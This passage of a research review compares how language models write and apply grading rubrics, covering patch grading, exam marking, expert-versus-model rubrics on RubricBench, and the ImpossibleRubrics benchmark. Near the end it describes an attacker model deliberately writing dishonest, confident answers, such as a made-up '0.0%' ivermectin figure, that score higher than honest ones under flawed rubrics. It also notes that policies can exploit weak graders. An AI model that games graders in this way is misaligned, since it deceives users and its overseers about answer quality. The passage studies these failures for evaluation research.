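| GPT-5, high effort | 55.0% ± 2.2 |

The scores rise with the grader's ability, but only by 2.4 points, and the error ranges overlap. Raghavendra and colleagues conclude that writing rubrics requires a frontier model but a lightweight one can grade with them, as Lin also found with examination papers. However, they tested a narrower range of graders, all from the GPT-5 family, than of writers, which ranged from Qwen3-32B to Opus 4.5. A grader as weak as Qwen3-32B might have done much worse.

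Gerek and colleagues repeated each step with the same models and found further evidence that the rubric matters more than the grading. Scores had a standard deviation of 0.02 when GPT-5.4 graded the same patches again with the same rubrics, and 0.08 when Sonnet 4.6 wrote new rubrics for the same problems. These differences mostly averaged out over many problems, and the chance of a working patch outscoring a failing one stayed between 82% and 84%. Chance variation between rubric drafts can therefore lead to the wrong patch being chosen on one problem, but it is unlikely to explain a gap of 9 to 11 points across 500 problems.

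Individual grading errors could still be large. Four patches to Django, a web framework, made the same correct change to a default setting and changed nothing else, but three scored 0.76 and the other scored 0.24. A patch to the astronomy library Astropy scored 0.94 even though a badly indented line stopped the program from loading.

### When rubrics and tests disagree

The hidden tests aren't a perfect standard either. In one coding problem, the plotting library Matplotlib crashes when a user saves a figure with a smaller plot inside it. Qwen3-32B's patch stopped the crash by treating the inner plot as a box of zero size. The patch passed the tests, but the inner plot was no longer positioned correctly in the saved figure. Sonnet's rubric required the fix to preserve the plot's size and position, so the patch rightly lost points.

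Raghavendra and colleagues had GPT-5 review cases like this, in which a patch passed the tests but scored below 0.7. GPT-5 classed 54% of the failed criteria as useful, often because the patch had missed the underlying cause or an unusual input. It classed the other 46% as unhelpful, for example because they required one particular fix or repeated another criterion. The paper reports no human check of these labels.

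Tests can also reject good patches. In a Django problem that Gerek and colleagues examined, a date with an impossibly large year caused a crash. The tests required the repaired code to return the exact text "0-0-0", which the problem description doesn't mention. Nine of fifteen systems submitted a sensible fix that earned a perfect rubric score, but all nine failed the tests. A good rubric writer gets no credit in such cases, so the share of problems solved may understate the quality of the best rubrics. A writer that has memorized the expected fix would have an unfair advantage.

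### Teaching smaller models to write rubrics

If strong models write better rubrics but are expensive, a developer might train a small model to imitate one. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Qwen3-32B on 2,000 *trajectories* from Sonnet 4.5. Each trajectory is a complete record of one rubric-writing session, including the searches, the files opened and the final rubric. The distilled rubric writer explores new projects on its own.

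The trained model made fewer errors with the tools, and the number and types of criteria it wrote came to resemble Sonnet's. Its rubrics also led to better choices of patches than the untrained model's rubrics did, and better choices than a second version of Qwen3-32B made after being trained on 4,696 patches with known test results to predict directly whether a patch was correct. The comparison with this second version probably favoured the rubrics, because GPT-5 graded with them elsewhere in the study, while the second version judged patches alone.

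The training rewarded Qwen3-32B for imitating Sonnet rather than for choosing working patches, so nothing in it pushed the model to do better than Sonnet. Writing the same number of criteria as Sonnet also doesn't prove that its judgment is equally good. The experiment shows that a weaker model can learn much of the procedure from a stronger one, but it doesn't show that a weaker model can write good rubrics without a stronger one to learn from.

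Small specialised rubric writers have since become common enough that *GenRubric* (2026) includes five as baselines. RubricGen-4B, from *Writer-R1*, writes rubrics for essays, stories, reports and other open-ended texts. For each rubric, its teacher, Qwen3-32B, listed 15 to 20 qualities that mattered for the request, merged them into 5 to 8, and then described what a text must do to earn each score. RubricGen-4B learned to produce the finished rubric directly from the request.

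To test these rubrics, the Writer-R1 team had other models draft a text, receive feedback based on a rubric, and revise up to four times. A separate model trained to score the WritingBench benchmark then rated the final version.

| Source of the rubric | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-V3.1 | DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, no revision | 0.745 | 0.795 | 0.796 |
| People | 0.803 | 0.824 | 0.838 |
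| Kimi-K2 | 0.809 | 0.855 | 0.849 |
| RubricGen-4B | 0.803 | 0.846 | 0.864 |

RubricGen-4B's rubrics were about as useful as those from people or from the far larger Kimi-K2. As in the medical experiments, having a rubric mattered more than who wrote it, although some of the gain may come from the extra drafts. The comparison doesn't include rubrics from RubricGen-4B's teacher, Qwen3-32B, so it can't show whether the smaller model's rubrics were better.

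The way Qwen3-32B wrote its rubrics made a larger difference. A Qwen3-4B policy trained with rubrics that were each written in three steps scored 0.863 on WritingBench, compared with 0.766 when each rubric was written in a single call. The single-call rubrics evidently left out a good deal that Qwen3-32B was able to include.

The policy's 0.863 is also well above the 0.788 that Qwen3-32B scored with its own answers, even though Qwen3-32B had supplied the rubrics, example texts and grades for training. But the policy received a rubric from RubricGen-4B with every test request. Qwen3-32B apparently answered without one, and might have scored higher with the same help.

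## Exam rubrics written once by a strong model and applied by cheap ones

In the software experiments, changing the rubric writer mattered much more than changing the grader, but the graders all came from one family of models. Lin tested graders more thoroughly in the exam study, using Any-to-Bench, a tool that turns published exam papers into tests for AI models. A developer prepares a rubric once and may use it thousands of times, so leaving the grading to cheaper models saves money if applying a rubric takes much less ability than preparing one.

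### The exam experiment

The frontier model GPT-5.6 Sol extracted the questions and rubrics. Lin uses "rubric" slightly more broadly than other researchers, to include the examining board's official answer as well as any criteria and point levels the board published. For each criterion, the grader chooses one of the defined levels, so an answer can earn partial credit.

The 24 questions come from Taiwanese national exams held between 2024 and 2026 and cover eight subjects, from mathematics to civics. Ten need short answers, ten need essays or other long answers, and four need drawings, which the models described in words.

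GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, both cheaper than their makers' frontier models, answered every question at low, medium and high reasoning effort (a setting for how much a model reasons before it answers). This produced six answer sheets, and Lin added a blank one and one with the official answers. Each of the six combinations of model and effort then graded all eight sheets three times. That made 144 rounds of grading with 24 verdicts each, or 3,456 verdicts.

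The two added sheets, one blank and one with the official answers, test whether the graders get obvious cases right. The blank sheet scored zero every time, and the official answers averaged 99.0% of full marks on the 16 questions that had them.

### How little the grader mattered

To measure whether graders are interchangeable, Lin uses the *intraclass correlation coefficient*, or ICC. It is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between answers:

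$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{answer}}+\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}+\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}}$$

The term $\sigma^2_{\text{grader}}$ is the variance due to some graders being more lenient than others. The term $\sigma^2_{\text{rest}}$ covers everything else, such as one grader giving a particular answer an unusually low score. An ICC of 1 means the score does not depend on who grades, and an ICC of 0 means it depends only on the grader and chance.

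The ICC can be low even when graders disagree only a little, if the answers' scores are close together. Suppose the answers' scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 and the graders' disagreements have a standard deviation of 0.05. The ICC is then 0.04/(0.04 + 0.0025), or 0.94. If the standard deviation of the answers' scores is only 0.05, the ICC falls to 0.5 with the same disagreements.

With one round of grading, the six cheap graders had an ICC of 0.922 (95% confidence interval 0.815 to 0.966). When scores were averaged over the three rounds, which removes some of the chance variation, differences between answers explained 95.6% of the variance and differences between graders explained 0.2%. The rest came from graders differing over particular answers.

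More reasoning effort improved Luna's answers, from 0.790 of full marks at low effort to 0.934 at high effort, but didn't improve Sonnet 5's. When the models were grading, effort changed the average mark each gave by at most 0.006. More effort did make the marks more repeatable. When Luna graded the same answer repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of 0.080 at low effort and 0.038 at high effort.

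Using frontier models as graders made little difference either. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 graded the same answers, and their marks differed from the cheap graders' average by 0.030 to 0.039. This is within the range for the cheap graders themselves, each of which differed from the average of the other five by 0.023 to 0.042.

Lin also looked for two common biases of AI graders, favouring longer answers and favouring their own, and found neither. Sonnet 5's answers were more than twice as long as Luna's but earned almost the same average score.

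### Taking the rubric apart

To find out what made the grading so easy, Lin chose 12 questions with more detailed criteria and had the six cheap graders mark the answers again with less guidance. Lin first removed the criteria and point levels, then the official answer too, which left the graders with only the question and the answer they were marking.

| | Full rubric | Official answer only | Neither |
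|---|---|---|---|
| ICC | 0.880 | 0.888 | 0.628 |
| Change in average score | – | +0.016 | +0.074 |
| Spread between the six models' answers (median) | 100% | 114% | 68% |

Removing the criteria had no measurable effect on reliability. Removing the official answer as well made the graders more generous and less consistent, and even the score for the sheet of official answers fell to 0.957. Reasoning effort now affected the grading, with Luna's marks differing from the full-rubric marks by an average of 0.143 at low effort and 0.114 at high effort.

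The spread shows how far apart the graders placed the six models' answers. It stayed at 108% for a mathematics question and 102% for a civics question, because a grader could work out those answers itself. It fell to between 30% and 36% on questions where the grader needed the official answer. Only five questions had enough spread to compare, so the medians are rough. The pattern still makes sense because, as Lin points out, a grader without the official answer has to solve the problem before it can mark a response.

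The finding that criteria are redundant doesn't extend to essays. Three of the 12 questions were essays with no official answer, so removing their criteria left the graders with neither criteria nor an answer to grade against. Even with a 26-level rubric, the graders scored the six models' essays within 0.04 of one another. The models may have written equally good essays, or the graders may be unable to judge prose, and only human graders could determine which.

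### Whose knowledge the rubric contained

Lin concludes that developers should spend money on a capable model for extraction. The experiment doesn't test this, because GPT-5.6 Sol did all the extraction, and a cheaper model might have done as well. In the PaperGym experiment on research plans, a weak extractor did less harm than a weak rubric writer.

The most useful thing Sol extracted was an answer key written by people. Sol had to find the official answer and copy it accurately, but didn't have to work it out. The study therefore shows that grading can be cheap when a trusted answer exists, which fits the gain from reference answers in medicine. It doesn't show that a strong model can supply knowledge that the key lacks.

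An earlier design, *RocketEval* (Wei, Wen and colleagues, 2025), relied more on the strong model. GPT-4o wrote 5 to 10 yes-or-no questions for each request, and small models answered them for each response. One request describes a diabetic patient with vomiting and abdominal pain and asks for the diagnosis. GPT-4o's first question is whether the response identifies diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood. The small grader doesn't need to diagnose the patient, because the question names the condition.

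Wei and colleagues call such checklists a distillation of knowledge from powerful models. GPT-4o had a reference response but no official key from an examining board. If it had written the wrong diagnosis into the checklist, every small grader would have marked down correct responses.

They compared the graders' verdicts with people's choices between pairs of responses. Two people agreed with each other 64.7% of the time. Random verdicts would agree with people 33.3% of the time, because a tie was a third option.

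| Grader | Its own analysis, no checklist | Six general questions | GPT-4o's checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 55.6% | 46.9% | 63.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 37.9% | 43.9% | 57.9% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 31.1% | 46.5% | 60.7% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 32.6% | 36.5% | 33.6% |

The general questions, about qualities such as accuracy and depth, helped much less than the checklists and made Llama-3-8B worse. Most of the benefit evidently came from what GPT-4o wrote about the particular request. But the checklists hardly helped Llama-3.2-1B, which remained close to chance.

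Small graders look better when they rank whole models. With the checklists, Gemma-2-2B's ranking of 12 models correlated at 0.965 with a ranking based on human votes, close to GPT-4o's 0.979. Averaging over about a thousand requests hides many individual mistakes. Using Llama-3-8B with checklists for 1,000 such evaluations would cost about $71, compared with $3,400 for GPT-4o.

### How weak a grader can be

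Lin's cheap graders were still capable models, so the study doesn't show how weak a grader can be. Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tested much smaller ones in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They gave Qwen3 models one criterion at a time and compared their verdicts with GPT-4o's. On general requests, weighted accuracy rose from 0.370 for the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.518 at 1.7 billion, 0.790 at 4 billion and 0.888 at 8 billion. On science questions, they used a measure that gives passes and failures equal importance, and even the 8-billion-parameter model reached only 0.609.

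Part of the problem was how the small models expressed their verdicts. Xie and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict GPT-4o's verdicts from the 1.7B model's internal activity, without changing the model. The classifier scored 0.875 on general requests and 0.835 on science. The small model's internal activity evidently contained much of the information needed for a good verdict, but its written verdicts didn't reflect it. The method still depends on a stronger model, because GPT-4o supplied the training labels.

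These results support the claim that applying a rubric takes less ability than writing one, but a grader still needs some minimum ability, which depends on the questions and on how developers obtain the verdicts. The results also come from fixed sets of answers, whereas during training a policy can learn to exploit a weak grader's mistakes.

### Agreement between graders

No person marked the exam answers, so Lin could show that the graders agreed but not that a human examiner would have given the same marks. The blank and official sheets would expose only gross errors. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, shows that a grader can be consistent and still agree poorly with people. Two graders with 7 and 8 billion parameters used a general rubric to mark each answer three times. They gave the same mark all three times for 92.3% and 97.3% of the answers, but their marks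 correlated at only 0.340 and 0.275 with the average marks of nine people. The answers came from a very small GPT-2 model, so the results may not hold for answers from better models.

Replacing the grader may not expose a bad rubric. In *Rubrics Carry the Standard* (2026), different Claude models applied the same checklists and agreed on at least 97% of individual checks. When repeated revisions had ruined a rubric, it failed in the same way with every grader.

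### When the grader has to judge prose

In *Aligning Autoresearch*, Li, Jin and colleagues (2026) seem to reach the opposite conclusion to Lin's, calling the quality of the grader "just as important" as that of the rubric. The researchers, most of them at Meta, wanted rubrics for training models to write well. They removed passages from research papers, stories and Wikipedia articles, had a model write replacements, and checked whether graders preferred the experts' originals.

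With ordinary model-written rubrics, the model's version of a paper section outscored the expert's every time. Li and colleagues then revised the instructions for writing rubrics over several rounds, looking for criteria that would favour the experts. On papers set aside for checking, the expert's average score went from 4.2 points below the model's to 2.76 points above it. The new rubrics rewarded selecting details carefully and keeping to the section's purpose, rather than covering the whole paper as the old ones had.

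Four graders then applied the improved rubrics. The weakest, Qwen3.5-27B, still scored the model's writing above the experts', by 0.55 points on stories and 0.39 on Wikipedia sections, while the other three favoured the experts. On research papers, all four favoured the experts by similar margins, so the choice among these graders made little difference there, although the rubric made a large one. The evidence that the grader matters comes from the stories and Wikipedia sections. It also depends on the expert's version always being better, which is likely given the prize-winning authors and highly rated articles selected, but not certain for every passage.

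Lin's results and these can both be right, because some criteria require more judgment from the grader than others. Comparing a chemistry answer with the official one requires little. Deciding whether the next page of a novel keeps the author's voice takes a good sense of style, and a rubric can list a consistent voice as a criterion without enabling the grader to recognise it. Lin's experiment is consistent with this, since reasoning effort began to matter once the official answers were removed. The agreement between Lin's cheap and frontier graders is weak evidence about prose, because the essay scores varied little.

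*Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows more clearly how a grader's ability matters when there is no answer key. Six Qwen2.5 models rated summaries of news articles on general qualities such as coherence and relevance. Their average correlation with experts' ratings rose from 0.133 for the 0.5B model to 0.550 for the 32B model, though the 3B model did worse than the 1.5B one. None of the six came close to agreeing with a separate panel of crowdworkers, whose ratings also had almost no correlation with the experts'. Without an answer key, how good a grader appears can therefore depend on which people it is compared with.

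Li and colleagues also suspect that a weak grader caused a disappointing training result. Training with the improved rubrics raised Qwen3.5-27B from 2.8 to 8.2 on stories but only from 2.7 to 4.0 on Wikipedia sections, on a scale where the expert's text scores 10. The grader may be to blame, but the Wikipedia task gave the model only a title and a section heading. The facts had to come from its earlier training, and a better grader could not have supplied them.

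## Model-written rubrics compared with human-written ones

The experiments so far mostly compared one model's rubrics with another's. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) compared models' rubrics with experts' and found a gap of 22 to 28 percentage points, which hardly shrank as the models became more capable. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues conclude that the models reason well enough but choose the wrong criteria. If that is right, using a more capable model to write the rubrics may help little.

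### The test

RubricBench consists of 1,147 pairs of answers, each labeled with the one people preferred. A grader has to pick the preferred answer, so guessing would score 50%.

The pairs come from existing collections, in which most choices are easy. Zhang and colleagues kept a pair if it met at least one of three conditions:

- The request makes several demands, some of them unstated. An explanation of blockchain for somebody's grandparents, for example, should avoid jargon.
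- The worse answer looks better, because it is at least 1.5 times as long, has neater formatting or sounds more confident.
- Judge models' reasoning about the pair contained at least two different kinds of error.

Two experts independently wrote yes-or-no criteria for each request without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer kept only the criteria both experts agreed on. Most of the rubrics have four to six criteria. Each model then judged pairs of answers without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the request, and with the experts' rubric.

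| Model | No rubric | Its own rubric | Experts' rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

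GPT-4o-mini, the weakest model tested, scored higher with a rubric written by experts than any other model did with a rubric it wrote itself. Each score has a standard error of about 1.5 points or less, so chance can't explain the gap. The models' own rubrics helped much less than the experts' did, adding between 1.6 and 6.5 points for every model except DeepSeek-v3.2, which gained 19.

### Missing and extra criteria

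To see what was wrong with the models' rubrics, Zhang and colleagues compared them with the experts' one criterion at a time. They used two measures:

$$\text{recall}=\frac{\text{experts' criteria that the model's rubric matches}}{\text{all experts' criteria}}$$

$$\text{"hallucination rate"}=\frac{\text{model's criteria that match no expert criterion}}{\text{all the model's criteria}}$$

Two criteria match only if they would pass and fail essentially the same answers. For example, "Is the explanation detailed?" doesn't match "Does it mention concept X?" Qwen3-30B-A3B did the matching, and people agreed with it on 79% of a sample of 200. The comparison covered five published methods for having a model write criteria, including RocketEval and OpenRubrics.

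| Method | Criteria per rubric | Recall | "Hallucination rate" |
|---|---|---|---|
| RocketEval | 4.4 | 35.4% | 54.1% |
| TICK | 6.3 | 26.3% | 74.1% |
| Auto-Rubric | 13.2 | 40.4% | 76.2% |
| CheckEval | 14.6 | 53.8% | 68.7% |
| OpenRubrics | 15.4 | 47.5% | 72.6% |

CheckEval had the highest recall, perhaps because it starts from general criteria that people chose. But even its rubrics missed nearly half of the experts' criteria.

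The name "hallucination rate" is misleading, because the rate counts every criterion missing from the experts' list, including sensible ones. Writing more criteria also raises the rate. If the experts wrote five criteria and a model wrote fifteen, including an exact match for each of the five, the other ten would still give it a rate of 67%. When Zhang and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate how necessary each criterion was, it put 17.9% of the models' criteria and 10.1% of the experts' in the lowest category, for irrelevant or invented requirements.

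How closely a rubric matches the experts' criteria is also a poor guide to how well it works. With Gemini 3 Flash as writer and grader, Auto-Rubric and RocketEval led to almost the same accuracy, 56.8% and 56.6%, despite their very different "hallucination rates". *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* reports a similar result for a small rubric-writing model. Reinforcement learning on preference pairs reduced the model's recall of the experts' criteria from 47.2% to 39.2% on RubricBench's instruction-following requests, but accuracy rose slightly, from 61.0% to 62.1%. The model dropped some explicit requirements, such as answering entirely in Spanish, and added general ones, such as accuracy.

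Some omissions did change the verdict. One user asks for Java code that converts SQL queries to MongoDB's format and handles "all the cases". The experts' rubric requires the answer to say that this is unrealistic and state which cases it covers. The model's rubric instead requires a software library that the user never mentioned, so it favours an answer that falsely claims to handle everything. Other model-written rubrics reward answers that the available information can't support.

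The gap was widest on safety. With OpenRubrics, Gemini 3 Flash chose correctly on 25.3% of the safety pairs using its own rubrics and 91.3% using the experts'. When a request asked for a fetishistic description of a real singer, the model's rubric required the details, while the experts' rubric required a refusal.

The instructions probably contributed to this. The OpenRubrics prompt asks for a checklist of whether an answer "strictly and accurately follows all directives" and doesn't mention safety, which the experts' guidelines list as a category. In *Support Vector Rubrics*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) instead prompted the rubric writer to consider how answers are likely to fail, and Gemini 3 Flash scored 50.0% on the safety pairs with its own rubrics. Their grading instructions were also different, so the new writing prompt may not explain all of the improvement. However, safety pairs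 make up only 7% of the benchmark and account for less than 5 points of Gemini 3 Flash's overall 27-point gap.

### More drafts and more revision

A model that omits a criterion from one draft might include it in another. Suppose each draft has an independent probability $p$ of including a particular criterion. The probability that at least one of $n$ drafts includes it is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each sampled rubric independently had a 10% chance of including a decisive criterion, the chance that at least one included it would be 34% with four rubrics and 97% with 32. Sampling more rubrics should therefore have helped if the models wrote the decisive criteria only occasionally. But GPT-4o-mini's accuracy fell from 48.0% with four rubrics to 46.8% with 32, and Gemini 3 Flash's stayed around 57%. Either the models almost never write the decisive criteria, or those criteria get lost among the many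 others.

Revision didn't help either. Over successive rounds, GPT-4o-mini went from 46.7% to 46.4% to 45.7%, and Gemini 3 Flash went from 58.0% to 58.6% to 58.2%.

Adding more of the experts' criteria did help. Gemini 3 Flash scored 75.4% with two criteria drawn at random from the experts' rubric and 85.3% with up to eight, while GPT-4o-mini's score rose from 64.5% to 72.7%. But the comparison with the models' extra drafts isn't quite fair, because only the experts' criteria had already passed a review. A fairer test would add unreviewed drafts from more people.

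Revision has worked better on other benchmarks when the model could compare answers. *Rubrics on Trial* (Yang, Pan and colleagues, 2026) tests each proposed criterion on answers written by a model. The model writes one answer that meets the criterion, then edits it so that it no longer does. It also writes a strong answer that ignores the criterion, then edits it to comply. The criterion stays only if a judge prefers the complying version in both pairs.

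The second comparison catches needless requirements. For a question about which of three numbers is prime, one proposed criterion required checking the options in at least two steps. A one-step answer was just as good, so the criterion failed the test.

Across nine sets of answer pairs from other benchmarks, this method raised average accuracy from 71.1% to 79.2%. When the judge compared only the rubrics' text, the average was 74.3%. Models can evidently recognise some bad criteria more easily from their effects on answers than from reading the criteria.

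On RubricBench, however, a similar approach made little difference. Tkachenko and colleagues' revisions brought GPT-5.1's rubrics closer to experts' on other benchmarks, but here their fixed procedure scored 59.8%, compared with 59.3% for GPT-5.1 working as an agent without it. Both figures exclude pairs with nearly equal scores.

### Errors that remain with experts' rubrics

Even with the experts' rubrics, the best graders were wrong on about 15% of pairs. Some of them marked an answer as failing an essential criterion and chose it anyway. In one programming task, the rubric required a complete replacement for a function. The grader marked one answer as lacking a complete replacement, then chose that answer for its better explanation.

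Other graders gave every criterion equal importance. When a request called for a screenplay about a real NFL quarterback, one grader decided that both answers failed that requirement, then chose the one that met the other four criteria. Another grader invented an extra criterion to break the tie when two answers about drinking water passed every criterion. Marking some criteria as essential, as Zhang and colleagues suggest, would address the equal weighting and the screenplay decision, but not the invented criterion.

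A grader may also be unable to check a criterion that is correct. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* describes a request for an answer containing the letter "p" at least 15 times. Two systems wrote this criterion correctly. One system's grader could run a program to count the letters. It found 16 in one answer and 13 in the other, and chose the right answer in all six runs. The other system's grader could only read the answers, and it chose the wrong one every time.

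Sun and colleagues examined 42 pairs that both their own method and the experts' rubrics got wrong. They attributed 19 of these errors to criteria that the grader couldn't apply reliably, 18 to matters of taste, and 5 to probable mistakes in the recorded preferences.

### Ability or knowledge of what people want

A rubric writer can choose the wrong criteria for two reasons. It may lack the ability to work out what a good answer needs, as when it misses that garlic in oil can cause botulism. Or it may lack knowledge of what people want, such as whether they prefer a short reply or a thorough one. A more capable writer should do better in the first case, but not necessarily in the second.

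The main results can't separate these explanations, because each model graded with the rubrics it had written. When every model graded with the experts' rubrics, the other six scored 9 to 12 points above GPT-4o-mini, compared with 8 to 14 points when each used its own. Better grading alone could account for most of that 8-to-14-point advantage, so the stronger models' rubrics may have been hardly better than GPT-4o-mini's.

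In a smaller study, Zhang and colleagues varied the rubric and the grader separately. Two people and a Gemini model graded 100 pairs with both kinds of rubric.

| Grader | Experts' rubric | Gemini's rubric |
|---|---|---|
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

Changing the rubric made a difference of about 30 points, compared with 7 to 9 points for changing the grader. This confirms that Gemini's rubrics were the main problem, but it doesn't show whether a stronger model would have written better ones.

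Tkachenko and colleagues tested several rubric writers on RubricBench, always with GPT-5 mini as the grader. The grader reached 57.5% accuracy with rubrics from a specialist 8-billion-parameter model trained on OpenRubrics data, only 2.3 points lower than with GPT-5.1's revised rubrics. Each accuracy figure has a standard error of nearly 2 points.

On four benchmarks, rankings from the 8B model's rubrics had an average correlation of 0.167 with rankings from experts' rubrics, compared with 0.428 for GPT-5.1's. But GPT-5.1 had seen example answers and, for some tasks, experts' reasoning. A specialist model with 30 billion parameters, given the same material, averaged 0.300, close to the 0.318 for GPT-5.1 working as an agent. In these tests, the material and procedure used to write the rubrics mattered at least as much as the size of the model.

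The way Zhang and colleagues selected the pairs also limits the conclusion. Without a rubric, GPT-4o-mini and DeepSeek-v3.2 scored about 40%, below the 50% expected from guessing, which suggests that the selection favored pairs that mislead models. The gap between model-written and human-written rubrics is probably smaller on ordinary requests. On three other benchmarks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B averaged 87.0% without a rubric and 78.5% with its own. Its rubrics made its judgments worse, but even the lower score left much less room for improvement than on RubricBench.

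Experts may also have an advantage because the benchmark measures agreement with other people's preferences. They didn't see the answers or choose the winners, but they may share conventions with the people who did, and keeping only criteria that two experts agreed on strengthens this effect. Still, experts don't always know what others want. For a request to write a short email saying that the user has no partners yet, their rubric rewarded completeness and favoured a longer reply with unrequested topics, but people preferred the short one.

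Experts' rubrics vary a good deal. In *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026), experts independently wrote rubrics for the same cases. The rubrics averaged 10.7 criteria, and any two for the same case differed by 3.6 criteria on average. Automated scores agreed with human scores about as closely as human graders agreed with one another. *FinAutoRubric* (2026) notes that experts' rubrics in one financial benchmark list many facts that the question doesn't ask for. A model that fails to reproduce such a list isn't necessarily a worse judge of the answer. In the medical experiments, human rubrics did no better than model-written ones that drew on a reference answer.

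Giving a model information about human choices can greatly improve the rubrics it writes, even if the model is no more capable. *RubricRAG* reports that showing a model rubrics for similar questions brought its own closer to the human ones, although versions that reasoned before writing produced less similar rubrics. Sun and colleagues learned criteria from people's preferences. For each of about 36,600 pairs of answers, they had GPT-OSS-120B propose criteria that would favour the answer people preferred. They built a bank of 1,024 criteria and used the same preferences to learn how much weight to give each one. For a new request, a small network selects six criteria without seeing the answers.

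| Criteria used by GPT-OSS-120B | Accuracy on RubricBench |
|---|---|
| None | 55.2% |
| Its own, written for each request | 59.0% |
| Learned from human preferences | 82.8% |
| Experts' | 83.1% |

GPT-OSS-120B both wrote the rubrics and graded with them, so a difference in model ability can't explain the gain of almost 24 points. The much newer GPT-5.4 scored 61.1% without a rubric and 60.3% with its own. The learned criteria also worked for GPT-4o-mini, which reached 80.3% with them and 51.8% with its own. They differed from the experts' criteria, disagreeing on 26.8% of pairs, and each set was right on about half of those.

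Most of the benefit came from identifying the most important criterion. Accuracy fell to 64.3% when the six selected criteria were weighted equally, but was 81.5% with the top criterion alone. A model may therefore list many reasonable criteria but fail to identify the one that would decide a person's choice.

The strong result from a single criterion is also a reason for caution, because the selection of pairs may have left a simple pattern, such as the preferred answer often being shorter. The training preferences also came from HelpSteer3, one of the collections used to build RubricBench. Sun and colleagues removed overlapping text, but their method could still have learned patterns specific to HelpSteer3. On the three other benchmarks, the learned criteria averaged 87.2%, no better than using no rubric.

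The RubricBench results suggest that model-written rubrics fall short more because models don't know what people prioritize than because they lack ability. A weak model could learn those priorities from records of human choices. But those records help only where people can tell which answer is better. On tasks beyond human judgment, rubrics based on them may reward answers that only look right.

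## Rubrics for questions that the evidence cannot answer

A model-written rubric may not require an answer to admit that a request is unrealistic, as with the SQL request in Zhang and colleagues' benchmark. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark, *ImpossibleRubrics*, around this kind of failure. Each task demands a definite conclusion that the supplied documents don't support, so an honest answer has to explain why it can't give one. They had eleven models write rubrics for these tasks and tested whether a false, confident answer could score at least as high as an honest one.

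### How missing evidence became "0.0%"

One task is to give the probability that ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug, prevents certain outcomes of COVID-19. The answer must be a single percentage to one decimal place, without hedging, and must also be faithful to the documents, which are excerpts from Cochrane's *Ivermectin for preventing and treating COVID-19*, a 2022 review of clinical trials. The reviewers found no trials of ivermectin for preventing infection. For hospital patients, three small trials gave a risk ratio for death of 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.14 to 2.51. Ivermectin might have prevented most of the deaths or more than doubled them, so the documents give no basis for a percentage.

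A Claude Sonnet model wrote a rubric with seven criteria worth 100 points in total. It gives 15 points for stating a single percentage, 15 for avoiding any language of uncertainty, and 5 for using only the supplied evidence. It gives another 20 for the figure "0.0%" for prevention, on the grounds that no trial exists, which treats a lack of evidence about an effect as proof that there is no effect. An answer claiming 0.0% scored 100, while an honest explanation scored 36.

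The rubric in the garlic example lacks a necessary criterion. The ivermectin rubric contains an incorrect one, so even a careful grader who applies it as written will reward the false answer.

### When a rubric counts as exploited

The benchmark has 169 of these tasks. In some, the evidence is too thin or the sources contradict each other. In others, the question has a false premise, assumes support that no document gives, relies on evidence that another document undercuts, or asks for a complete list of something that has no clear limit. Each task comes with a *certificate*, which states what an honest answer must acknowledge and what it must not claim. The rubric writer never sees the certificate.

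The test has four steps:

1. The rubric writer reads the question and documents and writes a rubric. Its instructions don't mention that a question may be unanswerable.
2. Claude Opus 5, the *attacker*, reads the rubric and writes an answer intended to score as high as possible, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5, the grader, uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one prepared in advance.
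4. Opus 5, now acting as the *verifier*, checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

Qin and colleagues call a rubric $r$ *exploited* if

$$J(a^*;r)\ge J(a_0;r)\quad\text{and}\quad H_c(a^*)=0$$

Here $J(a;r)$ is the grader's score for answer $a$, $a^*$ is the attacker's answer, and $a_0$ is the prepared honest answer. $H_c(a)$ is 1 if the answer satisfies certificate $c$ and 0 if it doesn't. Both conditions hold when the attacker's answer is dishonest and scores at least as high as the honest one. The ivermectin rubric meets both, since the false answer gave a figure of 0.0%, which violates the certificate, and scored 100 while the honest answer scored 36. If the false answer had scored 30, the rubric would have passed the test even though the honest answer scored only 36.

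The outcome nearly always depends on the second condition. In 2,100 recorded attacks, the verifier found 522 dishonest answers, and 514 of them scored at least as high as the honest answer. A sound rubric seems to work mainly by making honesty the best way to earn points, so that even an attacker trying only to maximize the score writes an acceptable answer.

### Results for the eleven writers

Qin and colleagues ran every writer on 150 of the tasks and on a set of 45 hard ones.

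| Rubric writer | Exploited, 150 tasks | Exploited, 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 10% | 51% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11% | 42% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13% | 67% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13% | 71% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
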